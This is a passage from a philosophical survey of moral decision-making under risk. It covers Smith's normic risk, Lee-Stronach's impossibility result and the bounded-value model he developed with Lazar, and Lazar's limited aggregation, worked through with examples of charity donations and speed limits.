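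Smith accepts that how an outcome is described can matter, because dividing it can reveal a part that is abnormal enough to ignore, and ignoring that part can change the expected values. But he proves that on his approach, unlike the odds-based rule, there is always a point beyond which further division makes no difference. One can therefore require the agent to describe outcomes as finely as possible and still get a settled answer.

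Smith can also use normic risk to answer Steele and Stefánsson's comparison between crossing a street to pick up $10 and gambling one's life for $10. Being run over on a quiet crossing would need explaining, whereas losing a gamble would not. A person who ignores the danger of the street is therefore not committed to accepting the gamble, even if the probability of death is the same.

However, the account has some odd results. Smith says you may not hand over a pill even if only one in a billion is poisoned. Yet you may drive to the pharmacy, which is a hundred times as likely to kill someone. A person who put saving lives first would surely choose the pill.

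The rule about alternatives creates a more serious difficulty for the official. If a death on any single journey would be abnormal enough to ignore, then a death on at least one of the year's journeys is equally abnormal, and she may ignore that too. But if there are fifty million journeys, each with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of a death, the chance of at least one death is over 99 per cent. Her verdicts are now consistent whether she judges the risks separately or together, but only because abnormality, unlike probability, doesn't accumulate. Smith admits that his theory can allow an agent to ignore a highly probable outcome, and he finds this troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and points out that his theory permits but doesn't require agents to ignore such outcomes. A stricter threshold would help the official only if it also made her count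 the danger of each single journey, and then the smallest risk could again override the passengers' interests.

### An impossibility and a possibility

*Morality, Uncertainty*, which Lee-Stronach published in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021, approaches the problem more generally. Critics had tested a few rules for risky choices and found them all wanting, but they had not shown that every possible rule must fail. Lee-Stronach states five conditions that an adequate rule should meet:

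- Action Guidance: every act with a morally relevant feature is either permissible or impermissible.
- Impermissible Risk: some acts are impermissible even though they are not certain to violate a moral constraint.
- Permissible Risk: some acts are permissible even though they might violate a constraint.
- Moral Equivalence: morally equivalent acts in morally equivalent situations are equally permissible.
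- Moral Dominance: if one of two acts is less wrongful than the other and equally good in all other ways, and the agent must do one of them, only the less wrongful act is permissible.

He then shows that theories which prohibit acts regardless of the alternatives cannot meet them all. Such a theory must judge a risky act by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. Since it permits some risks and prohibits others, it needs a fixed limit on something, such as the probability of a violation, the expected amount of wrongdoing, or the spread of possible results. But a long enough series of acts can exceed the limit even if each act falls within it. The acts are then permissible when described one by one but impermissible when described as a single course of action. Both descriptions cover the same conduct, so Moral Equivalence requires the same verdict on both.

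This result is less sweeping than it first appears, because the proof needs a further assumption, which Lee-Stronach leaves out of the main text for simplicity and supplies in a note and the appendix. He calls it Moral Separability, and it holds that how much one feature contributes to an act's moral value does not depend on the act's other features. Without it, a series of permissible acts might be wrong because of a feature that only the series has. He cites Seth Lazar and Sergio Tenenbaum, who try to avoid the result by rejecting this assumption.

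Lee-Stronach's argument from Moral Dominance does not need the assumption. If both available acts exceed the limit, a theory that ignores alternatives prohibits both, even when one is plainly less wrongful. Moral Dominance requires the theory to permit the less wrongful act. Defenders of the theory can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting Moral Dominance, which a strict absolutist who believes in genuine moral dilemmas might be willing to do. For everyone else, the argument is a strong reason to compare the alternatives.

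Comparing them is not enough, because a theory that adds up all values on a single scale will let a large enough benefit outweigh any wrong. But Lee-Stronach proves that some comparative rules meet all five conditions and never let benefits justify a serious wrong. One is the lexicographic rule, which ranks respect for other people above doing good. Correctly redescribing the states doesn't change expected values, so it doesn't change the rule's verdicts either.

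The rule in this proof has no threshold for ignoring improbable states. It satisfies Permissible Risk only because that condition is weak. The condition requires only that some risky act be permissible, and when every option is risky, the rule permits the least bad one. The proof therefore leaves the Risk Problem unsolved. Lee-Stronach defends the rule's strictness by arguing that doing good may have moral value only if one does no wrong. Adding his odds-based threshold would relax the rule but also bring back the divided week, in which the same act is permissible on one description and impermissible on another. To accept small risks without this inconsistency, the official needs a rule that counts every state and still lets a benefit outweigh a small enough chance of a death.

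## The bounded-value model developed with Seth Lazar

Lee-Stronach ends *Moral Priorities under Risk* by asking whether public safety, when it defeats passenger satisfaction, outweighs it, cancels it, or excludes it from the official's deliberation. His ranked scores don't settle this. The answer makes no difference to her choice when outcomes are certain, but it matters under risk.

If safety cancels satisfaction, pleasing passengers has no moral value when it means disregarding the lives of pedestrians. Martin Smith takes a view of this kind when he says that headaches count only after appropriate precautions. But the official may not know whether anything has cancelled the passengers' satisfaction. If the higher limit has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone, their satisfaction might be worth nothing, 99 per cent of its usual value, or something in between. Lee-Stronach asks whether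 value can be partly cancelled and knows of no theory that gives a general answer.

The idea that safety excludes satisfaction comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that some reasons are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. The official might have such a reason to decide on safety alone, whatever the passengers' satisfaction is worth. But it is unclear what happens to this reason as the danger becomes less likely. If it weakens, she presumably has to weigh it against the passengers' satisfaction, even though it is a reason to leave their satisfaction out of the decision.

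Outweighing is the simplest answer, and it doesn't lead back to infinite disvalue if each additional satisfied passenger adds less value than the one before. Lazar and Lee-Stronach build their defence of lexical priority on this idea in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*. Their article appeared in print in March 2019, after *Moral Priorities under Risk*, but the PhilArchive database has listed it since July 2017, and *Moral Priorities under Risk* cites it. The two models are alternatives that Lee-Stronach developed at about the same time.

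### A ceiling on the lesser good

The joint article answers the critics with their own method, orthodox expected utility theory. Every outcome gets a single finite value, and every state counts at its full probability. The only unusual feature is that the lesser goods have a bounded value function, on which each further benefit adds less and the total never passes a fixed ceiling.

In his thesis, Lee-Stronach illustrates the model with a donor who has $1,000. One charity, Save Life, distributes mosquito nets, and the other, Cure Headaches, distributes aspirin. Her money is enough to save one life or to cure ten thousand mild headaches. Saving a life is worth 10 units, and the value of curing headaches approaches 10 without reaching it. He draws this as a curve and gives no formula, but a simple formula with the right shape is

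value of curing *n* headaches = 10 × *n* / (*n* + 10,000).

Curing ten thousand headaches is then worth 5, and curing a million is worth about 9.9. No number of cured headaches is worth 10, so a donor who can save a life for certain should always do so.

Suppose that the nets are usually defective, so that a donation to Save Life has only a 0.01 chance of saving anyone. Its expected value is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Cure Headaches is reliable, and a donation to it is worth about 5, so the donor should cure the headaches. Under the model, she may not give up saving a life to cure headaches, but she may give up a small enough chance of saving one.

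This solves the Risk Problem without a rule for ignoring improbable states. On the formula above, curing one headache is worth about 0.001. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone on the way to the pharmacy lowers the expected value by only 0.000001, so the friend may make the drive. The answer does not depend on how anyone divides up the outcomes. It also does not depend on human limitations, so it holds for an ideal agent too.

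The model helps the official in the same way. If two speed limits carry risks of 5 and 5.0001 per cent, she can let the passengers' satisfaction outweigh the tiny difference. But if the higher limit exposes a million pedestrians to a one-in-a-million risk each, she should expect one death, which has a disvalue of 10. The passengers' satisfaction is always worth less than that, so she must refuse the higher limit. She does not have to decide first whether identified or unidentified risk matters.

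### The height of the ceiling

Let *v* be the value of a life, *c* the ceiling on the total value of curing headaches, and *p* the chance of saving the life. The chance is worth *p* × *v*. As the number of headaches cured grows, their total value approaches *c* but never reaches it. So curing enough headaches outweighs the chance of saving the life if *p* is less than *c*/*v*, but no number is enough if *p* is *c*/*v* or more.

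With the figures above, *c* and *v* are both 10, so the cut-off is 1. If an attempt to save a life might fail, curing enough headaches is therefore worth more. A 99 per cent chance of saving a life is worth 9.9, while curing a million headaches is worth about 9.901. The donor should therefore cure the headaches and let someone die whom she could almost certainly have saved. When the ceiling is as high as the value of a life, saving a life takes priority only if success is certain, which it almost never is.

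A lower ceiling avoids this. If *c* is 0.01 and *v* is 10, headaches can outweigh only chances below one in a thousand. The defender of lexical priority then has to justify setting the ceiling there. This is close to Jackson and Smith's demand for a principled threshold, although the cut-off works differently from the thresholds they criticised, because risks below it still count and whether they are outweighed depends on the number of headaches.

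### The second donation

The donor has given her $1,000 to Cure Headaches when she receives another $1,000, with the same two charities to choose from. Lee-Stronach calls this case Windfall. What she should do depends on whether the headaches she has already paid to cure affect the value of curing more:

| How she values the second donation | Save Life | Cure Headaches | She should give to |
|---|---|---|---|
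| On its own | 0.1 | about 5 | Cure Headaches |
| Together with the first | 0.1 | about 0.001 | Save Life |

His figure of 0.001 assumes a very sudden drop in value. On the formula above, the second donation would add about 1.67, and each further donation would beat Save Life until the tenth, which would add only 0.09. But a gentler curve only postpones the conflict. This conflict is a form of the Agglomeration Problem that has nothing to do with risk as such. It concerns the separability of acts, that is, whether to value an act on its own or together with the agent's earlier and later acts.

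If acts are always separable, the donor should choose Cure Headaches every time. Lee-Stronach objects that the donor could then create value by paying in instalments. On the formula, $1,000 given at once is worth 5. Ten payments of $100 cure a thousand headaches each. If the count restarts with every payment, each is worth about 0.91 and all ten about 9.1, though they cost the same and cure the same headaches as the single payment. Twenty such payments would total about 18.2, so curing twenty thousand headaches in small batches would outweigh a life, even though curing any number at once would not.

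The opposite rule, that acts are never separable, makes the value of curing a headache depend on remote history. If what matters is how many headaches people suffer, the donor would have to count every headache that anyone has ever cured. Nobody could know this number, and it seems irrelevant. If her own conduct is what matters, she only needs to count the headaches she has cured herself, but it is still hard to see why those should matter.

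One suggested reason is instrumental. Widespread headaches may cause fatal mistakes by doctors, drivers and police officers, and the first cures may do most to prevent these mistakes. This could explain why the total number of headaches in a society matters, but not why the donor should keep a personal count, because her own cures would make almost no difference to public safety.

### When earlier acts count

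Lee-Stronach therefore looks for a principle that makes only some acts separable. He first considers one from Lazar's *Moral Sunk Costs* (2018), which distinguishes the good an act does from the respect it shows to the people it affects. If the second donation would send more aspirin to the same people, it would do as much good as the first. But it would also favour them again over someone at risk of malaria, who would have lost two chances of rescue, totalling about one in fifty. That might be disrespectful to her, so the donor has less reason to help the same headache sufferers again. This objection does not apply if the second donation would help different people.

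That explains when earlier acts count, but it does not produce a ceiling. Curing each person's headache does the same amount of good, so in a single choice enough cures would outweigh a life. Lee-Stronach considers adding a penalty for disrespect that grows with repeated neglect. But the penalty would arise only after several choices, so it would not protect the life in the first one.

He prefers the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's principle of Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person has a claim on you if, other things being equal, you ought to promote her wellbeing. When claims compete, you may add them together unless each is much weaker than a claim on the other side. You could not justify someone's death to her by pointing to another person's headache or, on this view, to a million headaches. The ceiling therefore applies only when something much more important is at stake. In a choice between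 curing headaches and treating hangnails, headaches add up without limit.

Lee-Stronach extends the principle to claims that compete across time. A donor who will be able to save someone from malaria tomorrow should not spend all her money on aspirin today, just as ambulance crews do not help people move furniture between emergencies. In Windfall, if the same people still have the same claims, she should value her two donations together and give the second to Save Life. If the claimants are all different, she may value the second donation separately. She cannot avoid the ceiling just by finding new headache sufferers, because her neglect of the person at risk of malaria accumulates for as long as that person remains at risk.

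The count does start again when the person at risk changes, and this is a serious weakness. Suppose the donor makes a hundred donations over her life, and each could have given a different person a 1 per cent chance of survival. If each donation is valued separately, they should all go to Cure Headaches. She then passes up a 63 per cent chance of saving at least one life, and the expected number of lives she could have saved is one. If she had made a single choice about all the money, Save Life would have had an expected value of 10, more than any number of headaches. The official faces a similar problem because her decisions endanger different pedestrians each year. Lee-Stronach presents his proposal as only a sketch, but these cases are ordinary for a charity or a road authority.

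### What the numbers represent

Lee-Stronach can also use the bounded model to answer an objection to Voorhoeve's principle. Suppose you can save one life, cure a thousand migraines or cure ten billion mild headaches. The migraines outweigh the life, and the headaches outweigh the migraines. It seems to follow that the headaches outweigh the life, which contradicts the principle.

Voorhoeve would eliminate the headaches first, because they are irrelevant to the life, and then help the migraine sufferers. Johanna Privitera objects that this is unfair to the headache sufferers, whose claims outweigh those of the migraine sufferers. If we compared headaches with migraines first, we would eliminate the migraines and then save the life. Lee-Stronach compares all the options at once, with a ceiling on the value of headaches only. Since each option has a single number, the ranking cannot be circular.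 In his example, saving the life has the highest value. But he began by supposing that a thousand migraines outweigh a life, so he avoids the circle by abandoning one of the judgements that created it. At least one of them must be abandoned, but the model does not show why it should be that one.

Another objection, which Lee-Stronach credits to Lazar, is that numbers misrepresent Voorhoeve's reasons. Voorhoeve's principle concerns what people can justify to one another, and it treats them as separate individuals, not as containers of value. The numbers might also be redundant if they only restate a ranking the principle already produces. Lee-Stronach replies that they provide guidance about risk. If curing 100,000 headaches is half as important as saving a life, then curing them is as good as a 50 per cent chance of saving a life. This reply needs the ceiling to have a definite height, which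 Voorhoeve's principle does not supply. Under that principle, headaches never outweigh a life, whether the ceiling is just below 10 or close to zero.

### Unequal headaches

Smith objects that a ceiling requires us to place different values on the wellbeing of different people. In his illustration, one headache has a value of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾, and so on, while a death has −2. The second headache adds only half as much disvalue as the first, and the third only a quarter, although each is just as painful.

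A defender can answer that nobody in particular is the third sufferer, so the three people count equally towards the total. That removes any favouritism, but how much it matters to relieve your headache still depends on how many strangers have one. Lee-Stronach raises the same doubt at the end of *Moral Priorities under Risk*, where he asks why one passenger's pleasure should matter less because others are enjoying the ride.

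This also produces odd choices among headache cures. Suppose the donor can cure a million headaches for certain or take a 99 per cent chance of curing a billion. On the formula, the million are worth about 9.901 and the gamble about 9.900, so she should cure the million. If no life is at stake, Voorhoeve's principle removes the ceiling, and she should take the gamble, which cures 990 million headaches on average. Adding a third charity with a negligible chance of saving a life would therefore reverse her ranking of the other two. Lee-Stronach accepts that values can vary with the options available and cites the economist Amartya Sen in support. But it is hard to see why a charity she would never choose should affect how she ranks the other two.

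Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn criticise the general strategy in *Absolutism and its Limits* (2023). They agree that lives cannot be infinitely more important than minor ailments, and find a ceiling more promising at first sight because it allows well-behaved trade-offs between ailments and risks. But they argue that a ceiling "poses myriad problems" of its own.

### Claims and mere interests

In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar defends the priority of lives over headaches without a ceiling. He wants a decision theory for people who believe in duties that do not reduce to producing the best outcome, and he thinks advances in artificial intelligence have made such formal theories more urgent. Like Lee-Stronach, he starts from Voorhoeve's principle, but he uses it to decide which interests count first rather than turning it into a curve.

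Only some interests are protected by claims, and failing to serve those interests wrongs the people who have them. Lazar identifies them by asking what people would have a duty to give up. Yolanda would have to put up with a headache if that were the only way to save Xavier's life, so neither her interest in avoiding a headache nor anyone else's can compete with his interest in living. She would not have to give up her legs for him, so an interest in keeping one's legs does compete with his interest in living, and enough people's legs could outweigh it. Lazar's principle, Maximise Satisfaction of Claims, tells the agent to satisfy the weightiest set of claims first and to consider mere interests only if the options satisfy claims equally well.

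Smith's objection to the ceiling does not apply, because every headache keeps its full weight. The duty test also suggests a way to deal with risk. Yolanda may have to accept a headache to spare Xavier a 50 per cent chance of death, but surely not to spare him a one-in-ten-million chance. In the second case her interest would count against his. Lazar considers five ways of extending his principle to risk and finds the last most promising.

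In his approach, as in the bounded model, the value of one option can depend on another that the agent will not choose, because whether an interest is protected by a claim depends on which other interests are at stake. Lazar acknowledges that this can have counterintuitive results when there are several groups to help, such as people at risk of losing their lives, legs or fingers and people with headaches. He also raises the problem of repeated choices on a larger scale. A short drive to buy popcorn may be permissible despite the tiny risk of killing someone, but if enough people make such drives, someone will eventually die for the sake of popcorn. Counting each driver's earlier journeys would not prevent this, because each might drive only once.
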